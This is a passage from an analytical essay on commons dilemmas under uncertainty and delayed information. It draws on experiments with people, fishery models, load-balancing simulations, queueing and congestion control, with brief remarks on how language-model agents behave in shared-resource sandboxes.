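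When language models are on both sides of a market, the price may also become a worse guide to scarcity. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, compared language models with random bidders and a simple learning algorithm in repeated energy auctions. After a move to an unfamiliar environment, the language models still made more successful trades and larger gains than the algorithm. But when all the traders were language models, the price rose because sellers pushed it above the Nash equilibrium (the point at which no trader could gain by changing its own bid), not because energy was short. The sellers' share was still growing when the experiment ended.

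### How far an auction resembles a commons

In an auction, as in a commons, crowding leaves everyone worse off. In the example with three machines, the agent that raised its bid to 7.5 cents made the other winners pay 7 cents instead of 6. Similarly, a fisher who takes more than a fair share leaves the others with fewer fish to catch next month.

The auction, however, also charges the agent that caused the crowding. That agent pays 7 cents, the amount that the agent it displaced had offered for the machine. A GovSim fisher pays nothing for catching an extra ton, although those fish might have doubled by the next month if left uncaught. An auction can therefore make selfish agents hold back even if they don't know the capacity, provided that the cost matters to them. An agent with a large budget and a trivial task may still outbid one with a small budget and an urgent task.

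A high reserve price can make agents hold back when nothing is scarce, which wastes capacity. If the resource regrows, the price must also account for lost growth as well as current crowding. A fee on fishing in a lake, for example, would have to cover the growth that each ton caught would have added to the stock, and whoever set the fee would need an estimate of how many fish were left.

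## Taking from a stock of unknown size

People who share a stock often know its size only roughly. A survey might put a fish population between 400 and 600 tons, and the fishers must decide how much to catch before anyone knows the exact number. The uncertainty could make them careful, or it could lead each to catch more in the hope that the true figure is near the top of the range. In theory, slight uncertainty should make selfish users take a little less, and great uncertainty should make them take much more. Experiments with people support the second prediction better than the first.

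### The request game

Researchers usually study the problem with a game described in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018), a survey of 33 experiments. Each of $n$ users privately asks for an amount $x_i$ of a stock $S$. They don't know $S$, but they all know that it is equally likely to be anywhere between $a$ and $b$. They all get what they asked for if their total request $X$ is no larger than $S$, and nothing otherwise.

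A total of $a$ or less is always safe. Between $a$ and $b$, the chance that the stock covers the total is $(b-X)/(b-a)$, so user $i$ can expect

$$\pi_i = x_i\,\frac{b-X}{b-a}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{b-X-x_i}{b-a}$$

Asking for more pays as long as $b - X$ is greater than $x_i$, so each user stops where the two are equal. If all users ask for the same amount $x$, then $X = nx$ and $b = (n+1)x$. The equilibrium total is therefore

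$$X^* = \max\left(a,\; \frac{nb}{n+1}\right)$$

The maximum is there because nobody gains by leaving part of the guaranteed amount $a$ unclaimed.

A group that chose its total request together would compare $b - X$ with all of $X$, because every member loses its request in a failure. It would request a total of $b/2$, or $a$ if that is larger. A selfish user also puts the other users' requests at risk, but considers only its own possible loss.

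The table applies these formulas to five users and a stock that averages 500.

| Possible stock | Equilibrium total | Chance of success | Expected yield | Best total for the group | Its expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 450 to 550 | 458 | 92% | 420 | 450 | 450 |
| 400 to 600 | 500 | 50% | 250 | 400 | 400 |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 156 | 375 | 281 |
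| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 139 | 500 | 250 |

As the range widens, the equilibrium total first falls, to about 455 when the range is 91 units wide. It then rises, passing 500 when the range is 200 wide. When everybody knows that the stock is 500, taking one unit too many leaves them all with nothing. But when the stock could be anything up to 1,000, an extra unit raises the chance of failure by only a tenth of a percentage point, a small risk for the user who gets the unit.

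The best total for the group also rises between the last two rows, from 375 to 500. *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2014) points out that taking more under greater uncertainty can therefore be efficient when the game is played only once. If requests rise with uncertainty in an experiment, the increase may not all be overuse. But a total of 833 is far too high, because the group can expect little more than half of what it would get from the best total.

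Risk aversion reduces how much users request in equilibrium but does not remove the problem. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, gives users a utility of $z^c$ for an amount $z$, where a smaller $c$ means more risk aversion. Each user then requests the larger of $a/n$ and $cb/(nc+1)$. With $c = 0.5$, five users facing the widest range request 714 in total, still well above 500.

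The all-or-nothing rule makes the game harsher than many real resources. The rule suits an aquifer that lets in seawater once people pump out too much, or a server that stays overloaded after a surge, but not an API quota, where the provider refuses only the excess. Aflaki also models resources that deteriorate gradually, and finds that if the damage is slow enough, users take more when others do.

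### What people ask for

In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1990), groups of five requested points from a shared pool in 30 separate rounds. The pool averaged 500 points, and its range was 0, 500 or 1,000 points wide. Total requests rose with the width of the range, as the formula predicts for ranges this wide.

The same experiment paid some participants more per point than others. This shouldn't change the equilibrium requests of people who care only about their expected earnings, because doubling the value of every point doesn't change which request is best. Yet participants who earned twice as much per point asked for about 70% as many points. They seem to have given up some of their advantage out of fairness, so the equilibrium explains at most part of their behavior.

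Testing the predicted dip requires narrower ranges. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1995) used ranges with widths of 10, 70, 200, 380 and 560 around the same average. The formula predicts total requests of 495, 465, 500, 575 and 650, a fall followed by a rise. According to Mantilla, only 31 of the 60 participants followed this pattern, and people reacted less to the width than the theory predicted. The claim that a little uncertainty encourages restraint therefore has fairly weak support.

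Communication helps even when the size of the stock remains uncertain. Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022), in *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, put 318 students into groups of six. Some groups knew they could safely claim 100 tokens in total. For the others, the limit was 50, 100 or 150. Some of these groups were told that each limit was equally likely, and the rest weren't told the odds. In some rounds, the groups could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before claiming tokens.

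| | Limit of 100 known | Three limits, odds known | Three limits, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim per person, no messages | 16.5 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Claims over the limit, no messages | 23% | 62% | 55% |
| Average earnings, no messages | 12.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Average claim per person, with messages | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Claims over the limit, with messages | 5% | 45% | 36% |
| Average earnings, with messages | 15.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

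If all six had claimed 8 tokens, they would have stayed below the lowest limit and earned 8 each in every round. Groups that faced uncertainty and couldn't talk did worse than that. Groups that could talk chose better than their failure rates suggest. When each possible limit is equally likely, the best total claim for people who don't mind risk is 100, or 16.7 each, and a group that claims this much still fails a third of the time. Groups that could send messages claimed close to that amount on average.

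Many people dislike gambles with unknown odds, so not knowing the odds might make them more careful. Aflaki shows that this dislike can lower use if it is strong enough. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues found that claims in their experiment were slightly lower when the odds were unknown than when they were known, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that better information about the odds may help only if it identifies the limit with certainty.

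Users may also be unsure which of two estimates of the stock is right. Suppose five users believe it is either 250, with a 70% chance, or 300. If each asks for 50, nobody gains by changing their request alone, because asking for 100 would succeed only 30% of the time and so yield 30 on average. If each asks for 60, nobody gains by changing alone either. The other four requests total 240, so a user could safely get only 10, while asking for 60 yields 18 on average. The users can therefore get stuck with an expected 18 each when they could each have had a certain 50.

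*Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) tested games of this type. When the larger stock had a 30% chance, people's requests added up to one of the two possible stocks 70% of the time. That share fell to 28% when the chance was 70%, and rose to 78% when the larger stock was almost certain. People had the most trouble matching either amount when both were reasonable targets. A group may therefore do better with one rough estimate that everyone accepts than with two precise estimates to choose between.

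The same difficulty appears when people have to contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe. Mantilla reports that Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) expected a known threshold to leave only a problem of coordination, and an unknown one to encourage people to rely on others' contributions. Their experiment confirmed this, as groups with an unknown threshold pledged less than they needed and then contributed less than they had pledged. When the threshold is known, one person's shortfall can cause the catastrophe, so nobody can safely hold back, but when it could lie anywhere in a wide range, one person's contribution barely changes the odds of catastrophe.

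### When the game continues

A group playing a single round can lose at most that round's yield. If exceeding the stock also destroys the future supply, then in theory people should generally be more cautious when the stock's size is uncertain. Botelho and colleagues tested whether people do this. Groups of six could play up to ten rounds, and the game ended as soon as they asked for more than the stock. The program drew a new stock each round, from 270 to 730 for some groups and from 150 to 850 for others.

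With the wider range, a group could ask for a total of 150 each round and be sure of lasting all ten rounds. Each player would then earn 250 tokens, compared with 274 under the best possible plan and 31 under selfish play. No group followed this safe plan, and only one of the 300 wide-range games lasted all ten rounds. 55% of them ended in the first round, compared with 46% of the games with the narrower range.

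In the wide-range games that ended immediately, the total request averaged 688, very close to the selfish equilibrium of 702. This is weak evidence that people played the equilibrium, because games with large requests were the most likely to end. Across all games, the first total request averaged about 597 with the wider range and 484 with the narrower one. People were less greedy than the equilibrium predicts, but they still requested more when the range was wider. The best plan does the opposite, starting with a total of 150 for the wider range and 270 for the narrower one.

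Giving a resource a later use can lead people to take less of it. In *Linking Appropriation of Common Resources and Provision of Public Goods*, the same researchers added a second stage in which people could spend what they had obtained on a project that benefited everyone. People asked for less in the first stage when they knew that the second stage depended on the first.

Warnings that a stock is running out seem to wear off. In an experiment Mantilla describes, people drew water from a reservoir of unknown size and then read that it was almost empty. They took less for three rounds and then returned to their earlier level, apparently because the water had not run out.

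Some evidence suggests that uncertainty eventually leads to more restraint. In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025) had 83 pairs of unpaid players take units from a pool. If a pair took no more than half, the pool refilled. If they took more than half but not everything, it stayed depleted, and if they took everything, the game ended. Some pairs knew that the pool held 100 units. Others were told that it held between 80 and 120, when it actually held either 80 or 120.

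Before the first depletion, players who didn't know the stock's size took an average of 39 units per round, compared with 30 for those who did. A player who wanted to be certain of a refill could have taken 20. After depletion, the averages fell to 11.5 and 9.8. Spencer and colleagues describe the fall as especially pronounced among the uncertain pairs. Their fall was larger in units but similar in percentage terms (71% compared with 67%), and the test for a difference between the two falls was not significant.

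By the time the uncertain pairs took less, depletion had revealed how much was left, and everyone had a smaller pool to take from. So the drop doesn't show that people become careful while the size is still hidden. The uncertain pairs took more at first and exhausted the pool sooner, so the study fits the older experiments better than its abstract suggests.

Two other results in Mantilla's survey go against the general pattern that missing information raises use, and they show that the effect depends on which fact is missing. In one experiment, people who received feedback each round extracted about the same amount whether or not they knew the formula for their payoffs. In another, people asked for less when they didn't know how many others were sharing the pool.

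### Incentive, optimism or cover

In the request game, selfish users have a reason to ask for more when the range of possible stock sizes is wide, even if they estimate everything correctly. But people may also ask for more because they expect the stock to be large, or because uncertainty lets them be greedy without looking greedy. Better estimates would correct optimism, but limiting the requests of selfish users whose beliefs are already calibrated requires an agreement or a price.

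The earliest data show signs of optimism. Participants in Budescu and colleagues' experiment expected a larger pool when the range was wider, although the pool's average size was always 500. They also expected others to request more. Someone who wanted to punish greedy partners by overdrawing the pool would not need to believe that it was large, so punishment is an unlikely explanation.

In *Overharvesting of resources of unknown size*, Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling (1999) tried to separate the explanations by giving groups of people different tasks. One group only guessed the size of the resource, another made requests whose outcome didn't depend on anyone else's choices, and a third made requests in a shared game. Requests rose more with uncertainty than guesses did, whether or not other people's requests mattered. They concluded that people were optimistic about outcomes that would benefit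 them, and found no support for selfishness towards others as the cause.

In a second study, *Outcome-desirability bias in resource management problems* (Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling, 1999), people saw numbers representing past sizes of the resource, either one at a time or all at once. When people saw the numbers one at a time, they asked for more if the numbers varied widely, but their estimates of the size didn't change. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute this to selective memory, in which people planning a request remember the large numbers better.

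But a wider range can raise requests more than guesses even without optimism. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a lone user's best request is 375 when the range is 250 to 750 and 500 when it is 0 to 1,000, although the best guess is 500 both times. To detect optimism, researchers therefore have to compare requests with the best request for each range, not only with guesses. The evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it is also limited, according to Krizan and Windschitl's review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*.

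The argument that uncertainty gives people cover for taking more rests on which people it affects. When people know the size of the stock, an equal share is an obvious standard, and anyone who takes more has visibly broken it. When they don't, a large request could be an honest mistake. According to Mantilla, de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues (2006) began by measuring how much participants cared about other people's payoffs. Competitive and individualistic people asked for more when the stock was uncertain, while cooperative and altruistic people did not. If optimism alone explained the larger requests, it should have affected the cooperative people too.

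Other people also accept ignorance as an excuse. In another experiment that Mantilla describes, participants learned how much earlier users had left and whether the previous user had known the size of the stock. If that user had known, participants responded in kind, taking selfishly when little was left. If not, they split the remainder equally with the next person. Having to justify requests to the group makes the excuse harder to use, and it reduced greed under uncertainty.

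All of these explanations probably contribute. The strategic incentive is the most certain, because it follows from the payoffs alone. It is less clear from the experiments how much optimism adds, and cover seems to matter mainly for people who already want more than an equal share.

### One manager and an uncertain lake

Poor information about a stock can cause losses even without competition. In an experiment by Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (*An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, 2009), each participant was the sole owner of a simulated fishery, so they had nobody to compete with or hide from. They still fell further short of the best possible result when they had worse information about the stock and its growth.

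The classic advice for such a manager is William Reed's 1979 constant-escapement rule, where escapement is the amount left after the harvest. Reed showed that when growth varies randomly but the manager can measure the stock accurately before each harvest, it is best under fairly general conditions to leave the same amount every season. The manager catches whatever exceeds that amount, or nothing if the stock is below it.

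In the GovSim lake, fish double each month up to 100 tons, so Reed's rule is to leave 50 tons. When the lake holds 60 tons, the rule allows a catch of 10, which lets the lake return to 100. A catch of 30 would also be sustainable, but it would keep the lake at 60.

The rule depends on an accurate measurement of the stock. If the manager overestimates the fish in the lake by 20 tons, 30 tons will remain after the harvest instead of 50. *Growth and Measurement Uncertainty in an Unregulated Fishery* (Johannesen and Skonhoft, 2009) treats measurement error separately from random growth. Clark and Kirkwood (1986) dropped the assumption that the manager knows the current stock, and Sethi and colleagues (2005) combined measurement error with random growth and catches that differ from their target. In these models, leaving a constant amount is no longer generally the best policy.

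Uncertainty about the size of a stock doesn't always justify catching less. Suppose the lake holds either 60 or 100 tons, and the manager will fish this month and then take everything next month. Catching 10 tons is always sensible, because at least 50 remain to double. Each ton caught beyond that, up to 50, reduces next month's catch by two tons if the lake holds 60, but has no effect if it holds 100, since the lake will be full again. If the probability that the lake holds 60 tons is $p$, an extra ton caught now reduces next month's expected catch by $2p$ tons, so catching it is worthwhile if $p$ is below one half.

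| Chance that the lake holds 60 tons | Catch if the manager trusts the average | Best catch | Expected two-month total at the best catch | Gain from knowing the exact size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 | 50 | 126 | 12 |
| 50% | 30 | Anything from 10 to 50 | 110 | 20 |
| 70% | 22 | 10 | 110 | 12 |

A manager who treats the average as the true size catches too little in the first row and too much in the last.

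The case for restraint is stronger when the manager will fish for longer. Suppose the manager fishes indefinitely, values all months equally and learns the lake's exact size from next month on. With a 30% chance of a small lake, the best first catch falls from 50 tons to 35. If the manager catches more than 35 tons, a small lake will start next month below 50 tons, so each extra ton caught would otherwise have doubled twice before the manager could fish again. An extra ton now therefore reduces expected later catches by $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ tons, which is more than the ton gained. If a mistake could destroy the lake permanently, the manager should be even more careful.

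The right correction for a noisy measurement also depends on the reading. An unusually high reading is probably too high, and an unusually low one too low. Suppose the lake usually holds about 80 tons, and this figure and the survey are equally reliable guides to the current stock. The manager should then expect about 90 tons after a reading of 100, and about 70 after a reading of 60. The manager should therefore catch less after the high reading, and more after the low one, than someone who believes every reading.

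Later work treats this as a partially observed decision problem. The manager assigns a probability to each possible size of the stock and updates these probabilities after every survey and harvest. The best catch depends on the whole set of probabilities, so two managers with the same average estimate may need different catches. The method can also account for what the manager would learn from a decision, for example how quickly the stock recovers after a larger catch. But it needs a model of growth and of survey errors, and a wrong model can make the manager confident in a wrong estimate.

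### What a survey is worth

The last column of the table shows the most fish, in tons, that the manager should give up for an exact survey. Such a survey is worth most at even odds, when the manager knows least about which catch is right. Less reliable surveys are worth less. At even odds, a survey that correctly identifies the lake as small or large 80% of the time raises the expected total from 110 to 122 tons, so it is worth 12 tons, compared with 20 for an exact survey.

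The same survey is worthless if the manager is already 90% sure that the lake is large. Even after a report that the lake is small, the chance that it is small is only about 31%, so the manager should still catch 50. In this example, information has value only when some possible result would change the catch.

A survey can raise the expected yield more for several selfish users than for a group that acts as one. In the request game, narrowing the range of possible stock sizes from 400–600 to 450–550 raises the expected yield from 400 to 450 for a group that acts as one. For five selfish users it rises from 250 to 420, because the narrower range also weakens their incentive to ask for too much. This comparison assumes that the survey leaves the middle of the range at 500. Botelho and colleagues' groups requested less and lasted longer with a narrower range, but almost half of their games still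 ended immediately. A survey that leaves a wide margin of error is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement among the users.

### Running the request game with language models

The main language-model sandboxes don't vary how precisely agents know the size of the stock, so we can't tell from them whether a model would respond to a wide range of possible sizes as people do.

The request game would be easy to run with language models, but the results could be misleading. When five users face a range of 0 to 1,000 units, a model that works out the equilibrium would request about 167, but so might a model that is simply optimistic about the stock's size. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking the model to guess the size and by giving it the stock to itself, where the best request is 500. They would need to test narrow ranges as well, because the theory predicts that uncertainty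 reduces the total requested only when the range is narrow. A model that requested more as soon as the range widened from 10 to 70 units would be departing from the selfish equilibrium.

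## Acting on an out-of-date report

In the request game, users take too much because they don't know how large the stock is. Users can also take too much when their figure for the stock is exact but out of date, even if they follow a rule that would be safe with a current figure.

### A lake and last month's figure

In GovSim's lake, taking half of the stock is always sustainable. Suppose a disease kills 40 of the 100 tons just before a harvest. Fishers who read the new figure take 30 tons, the remaining 30 double, and the lake stays at 60 tons without recovering to 100.

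If the reports are a month old, the same rule empties the lake.

| Month | Tons in the lake | Tons in the report | Catch | Tons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 (they try to take 30) | 0 |

Nobody broke the rule, and each report was accurate for the month it described.

With a current figure, next month's stock is $2(S(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(t)) = S(t)$. With a month-old figure, below the ceiling of 100 tons, it is

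$$S(t+1) = 2\left(S(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(t-1)\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(t+1) - S(t) = S(t) - S(t-1)$$

The lake therefore loses the same amount every month as it lost in the first. If a disease kills only 10 tons of fish, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 80, then 70, until none are left. Gains repeat in the same way, so a lucky month could let the stock climb back to 100, but once it reaches zero it stays there.

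The fishers can protect the lake by taking a smaller share of the reported stock. The last column of the table gives the lowest level, in whole tons, to which a full lake can suddenly drop and still recover when reports are a month old. These figures leave out GovSim's rule that a stock below 5 tons collapses for good.

| Share of reported stock taken | Monthly catch from a full lake | Lowest level that allows recovery |
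|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 tons | None below 100 |
| 45% | 45 tons | 69 tons |
| 40% | 40 tons | 56 tons |
| 30% | 30 tons | 37 tons |

Fishers who take 40% give up a fifth of their usual catch, and in return the lake's fish stock survives the disease. The stock falls from 60 tons to 32 before it starts to recover.

The fishers could also correct the old figure. In month 2, they read that the lake held 60 tons in month 1, and they know they took 50. The remaining 10 tons doubled, so the lake must now hold 20. They should take 10, which would keep the lake at 20 instead of emptying it. This calculation requires the growth rule and everyone's catch, both of which GovSim provides. It wouldn't have helped in month 1, because they had no record of the disease.

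### How much delay a harvest can stand

Half is the most that anyone can keep taking from a stock that doubles, so it isn't surprising that small errors are fatal. Logistic growth is more forgiving. If users take a share $h$ of the stock as it was $d$ rounds ago, then

$$S(t+1) = S(t) + rS(t)\left(1 - \frac{S(t)}{K}\right) - hS(t-d)$$

As before, $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the most that the resource can hold. If $h$ is smaller than $r$, growth exactly replaces the catch at $S^* = K(1 - h/r)$. Write $u(t)$ for the stock's distance from $S^*$. As long as that distance is small,

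$$u(t+1) \approx (1 - r + 2h)\,u(t) - h\,u(t-d)$$

The last term is the users' response, which corrects the error of $d$ rounds ago and not the present one. For $r = 0.8$, small disturbances die out whenever $h$ is below 0.8 if $d$ is 0 or 1. At $h = 0.8$ the users would take more than a stock of any size could replace, so by this test one round of delay does no harm. With $d = 2$, disturbances die out only if

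$$3h^2 + (1-r)h < 1$$

For $r = 0.8$, this means that $h$ must be below about 0.55.

The largest lasting catch comes from taking a share $h = r/2$, which is 0.4 here. At that share the first coefficient equals 1, and for delays of two or more rounds the condition simplifies to $h < 2\cos\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right)$. The limit on $h$ is 0.62 for a delay of two rounds, 0.45 for three and 0.35 for four, so users who take that share can tolerate reports that are three rounds old but not four.

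These conditions concern local stability, meaning recovery from small disturbances. A large shock can still empty a stock that meets them. Suppose $K = 100$, $r = 0.8$, $h = 0.4$ and $d = 2$, so that the stock settles at 50. If a shock cuts it to 25, it falls to about 12 and then recovers. If the shock cuts it to 20, the users keep taking 20 units for two more rounds, because their reports still show 50, and the stock runs out in the third round. With current reports, the stock would have started to recover immediately.

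Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, proved similar results for a population that grows continuously between harvests. Delay doesn't change which share gives the largest steady yield. That yield is always locally stable if the figures are one harvest old. If they are two harvests old, it is stable only when the population grows slowly enough, with the limit at a growth rate that would multiply a scarce population nearly sevenfold between harvests. Faster growth can destabilize the population because it raises the best share to take, and with it the size of a mistaken catch. In one of their simulations, a fast-growing population started fairly near its best level, swung up and down slightly and was extinct by the seventh harvest.

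Lawson and Braverman also show that a sharp enough drop leads to immediate extinction even when the figures are only one harvest old. They suggest that delay could explain why some exploited species disappear suddenly, although most models without delay predict a gradual decline. This is possible, but their model assumes that people can take the planned amount however scarce the animals are. That assumption fits a quota set in tons and fished with good equipment. If managers limit fishing effort instead, the catch falls as fish become harder to find, so the present stock affects the catch even if nobody has measured it.

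### The rush to the idlest server

Out-of-date reports do less lasting harm to a service, because its capacity returns every period. But when users can choose between servers, an old report can lead them all to choose the same one.

Suppose ten servers can each complete ten jobs between reports. The latest report shows one server idle and nine with a single job waiting. If users send all of the next 90 jobs to the idle server, it completes ten and leaves 80 waiting, while the other nine each finish their one job and then sit idle. If users spread the 90 jobs evenly instead, the servers complete every job. Ezaki and colleagues saw similar crowding among language-model agents.

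In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers receiving enough jobs to use 90% of their capacity. Each new job could go to a random server, to the least loaded of two or three random servers, or to the least loaded of all. Choosing the least loaded of all worked best when the load reports were current, but did worse than choosing at random when they were only slightly old.

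Comparing two random servers worked best over a wide range of delays. When jobs chose one server at random, they spent an average of ten mean service times waiting and being served. When they compared two, the average was 3.2 with reports one mean service time old, 4.9 with reports five mean service times old and 6.7 with reports ten mean service times old.

Comparing two randomly chosen servers works well because it limits how many jobs one server can receive. With 100 servers, each job has a 2% chance of including a particular server in its pair, so a server that looks idle gets at most twice its fair share of jobs. With three choices, it can get three times its share, and when every job checks the whole list, it can get all of them. Comparing three servers can therefore be worse than comparing two when the reports are old, even though it uses more information. When the reports were very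 old, even comparing two was worse than picking one at random.

The age of the reports matters less if it varies. In another simulation, each job got a report of random age, with the same average age as before, and every strategy that used the reports did far better. Mitzenmacher gives two likely reasons. Jobs that arrive together get different reports and so go to different servers, and some of the reports are almost current.

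These are simulations, but the engineers of a real system, TranSend, also saw queue lengths swing rapidly when they updated load information periodically. Newer systems still have this problem. According to *Balanced allocation* (2026), software that spreads requests across servers around the world can't have perfect information about each server, and the information it has may be out of date.

### Two queues and a critical delay

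Hospitals in the United States sometimes advertise their emergency-room waiting times. *Managing Information in Queues* (Pender, Rand and Wesson, 2016) reproduces one hospital's web page, captured at 4:04 pm, that gave a wait of 12 minutes as of 3:44 pm. If patients choose between two hospitals using figures like this, the queues can start to swing once the figures are old enough.

In the paper's model, $\lambda$ people arrive per unit of time and each takes $1/\mu$ on average to serve. They read how many people were in each queue $\Delta$ ago and tend to choose the shorter one. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the numbers of people, the share joining the first queue is

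$$\frac{e^{-q_1(t-\Delta)}}{e^{-q_1(t-\Delta)} + e^{-q_2(t-\Delta)}}$$

A difference of one person makes the shorter queue about 2.7 times as popular as the longer one. When the difference $v = q_1 - q_2$ is small, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\,v(t-\Delta) - \mu\,v(t)$$

The first term comes from new arrivals, who respond to an old difference. The second comes from departures, which are faster from the longer queue and so reduce the present difference. If departures have the stronger effect ($2\mu > \lambda$), the queues settle regardless of the delay. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2\mu$, they settle only when the delay is shorter than

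$$\Delta_{cr} = \frac{\arccos(-2\mu/\lambda)}{\sqrt{\lambda^2/4 - \mu^2}}$$

With a longer delay, people keep joining a queue after it has become the longer one, so the queue lengths swing back and forth indefinitely.

For $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 1$, each queue would settle at five people, and the critical delay is about 0.36 mean service times, or 22 minutes if the average visit takes an hour. With ten times as many arrivals, the critical delay falls to just under two minutes, so a busier system needs much more recent reports.

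The model probably exaggerates this effect in large systems. It assumes that a difference of three people matters as much between queues of 50 as between queues of five. It also assumes that everyone's service starts immediately, so the people in its "queues" are being served rather than waiting. Having to wait could make the swings better or worse.

Pender and colleagues also studied reports that give an average over a recent period. With the same arrival and service rates, the queues settled when people saw the average over the last two mean service times. The data in such a report are one mean service time old on average, well beyond the critical delay for a single old figure. Like the random ages in the server simulations, the report mixes recent information with old. But this period is only just short enough, since the formula for averages puts the limit at about 2.1 mean service times.

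### Adjusting to late yes-or-no signals

Computers that send data over a network often have even less information than these patients. They can't observe how busy each link is, but they can detect, after a short delay, whether they are sending too much.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, asked how senders should respond if their only feedback is one bit, which shows whether the load in the last interval was above a target. The senders know neither the target nor how many others there are. The paper recommends additive increase and multiplicative decrease. If sender $i$ has a load of $x_i(t)$, then

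$$x_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} x_i(t) + a & \text{if the load was not too high} \\ b\,x_i(t) & \text{if it was} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is positive and $b$ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose two computers share a link with a target of 100 packets per interval. One starts at 10 and the other at 70, and they use $a = 5$ and $b = 1/2$. Each adds 5 per interval until they reach 25 and 85, which together exceed the target, so they drop to 12.5 and 42.5. The gap between them stays at 60 while they add, then halves to 30 when they drop. They next exceed the target at 37.5 and 67.5, and the gap halves again to 15. The computers approach equal shares although neither receives information about what the other is sending. The gap would never close if they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving. If they multiplied their rates by a fixed factor for increases as well as decreases, one would always send seven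 times as much as the other.

However, the total never settles. In this example it keeps climbing from just over 50 to just over 100 and dropping back, so about a quarter of the target is unused on average. A smaller cut would waste less, but the computers would take longer to reach equal shares.

The proof assumes that all senders receive the same signal, cooperate, and finish responding before the next signal. With longer delays, the senders keep adding packets after they pass the target. If 100 senders add 5 packets each per interval, every extra interval of delay adds 500 packets to the overload. Old overload signals also keep arriving after the senders have halved their loads, and a second halving would leave them at a quarter of their load before the first cut.

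TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, avoids most of this by changing its sending rate more slowly when feedback takes longer to arrive. In its classic form, a sender sends about one more packet each round trip (the time it takes to send a packet and receive confirmation) and reduces its rate at most about once per round trip.

A program that sends enough requests to adjust their rate could treat a 429 status code as the same kind of signal, but an agent with a single request has no rate to adjust. A refusal also comes later than the signal Chiu and Jain had in mind, an early warning like explicit congestion notification.

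The rule is much less suitable for a stock, such as the fish in a lake, because users have to exceed the limit repeatedly to find out where it is. Exceeding the limit on a network causes a short queue, but each excess in a lake leaves fewer fish to breed, and the largest excess might leave none.

### Smaller responses, randomness and fresher reports

Reacting less strongly is the most general remedy, since it helps with both stocks and capacity. In the two-queue model with $\lambda = 10$, if people reacted half as strongly to a difference between the queues, the critical delay would rise from 0.36 to 0.87 service times. If they reacted a fifth as strongly, no delay would cause lasting swings. *Queues with Delayed Information* (2022) examines how the critical delay depends on the way customers value a shorter queue.

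A manager can respond less strongly to reports and lose little yield. For the population that died out in Lawson and Braverman's simulation, taking 65% of the reported number gives the highest yield. By their formulas, any share below 56% is locally stable whatever the delay. A share just under that limit yields only about 4% less, because the yield changes little near its maximum.

The size of the swings depends on the users' combined response. As in a cobweb market, twice as many users can produce the same swings if each responds half as strongly, so users who don't know how many others there are can't tell how cautious to be. Weak responses also make users slow to take advantage of real changes, such as a server coming back after a failure.

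Randomization requires less knowledge and no agreement on how much to take, but it only spreads users among alternatives. It can keep one server from being crowded while another is idle, but it can't help when all the servers are full and retries are adding to the load. It also can't help when every fisher draws on the same stock in a single lake.

Individual users may also have a reason not to randomize. Mitzenmacher tested this by sending some jobs to whichever server looked least loaded, while each of the rest picked two servers at random and went to the one that looked less loaded. The table gives the average time jobs spent in the system. These times and the ages of the reports are in units of the mean service time.

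| Age of reports | Share of greedy jobs | Greedy jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.03 | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| 10 | None | – | 6.74 | 6.74 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.89 | 6.81 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 | 8.91 |

Greed helped the greedy jobs and did little harm to others when reports were fairly fresh, but when reports were old it slowed every job, and the greedy ones most of all. Self-interested users might therefore avoid greed where it is most harmful, but only if they know how old their reports are and how many others are being greedy. Greedy jobs sometimes also had less variable times even when their average time was worse, so a user with a deadline might still prefer greed.

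Fresher reports address the cause more directly. Engineers measure freshness by the age of information, which is how long ago an agent's newest information was recorded. If a server reports its load every $T$ seconds and each report takes $d$ seconds to arrive, the age rises from $d$ to $d + T$ and then drops back to $d$, so it averages $d + T/2$. With a report every ten seconds and a two-second delay, the average age is seven seconds. Halving the delay reduces that to six seconds, while sending reports twice as often reduces it to 4.5. But more frequent reports use more capacity, and they arrive later if they have to queue.

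Whether a seven-second-old report is out of date depends on how much users can change the resource in that time. Such a report would be excellent for a lake but poor for a server whose jobs take a tenth of a second. Even slightly old reports made the least-loaded server a bad choice, so fresher reports may help little on a busy system if users still respond too strongly.

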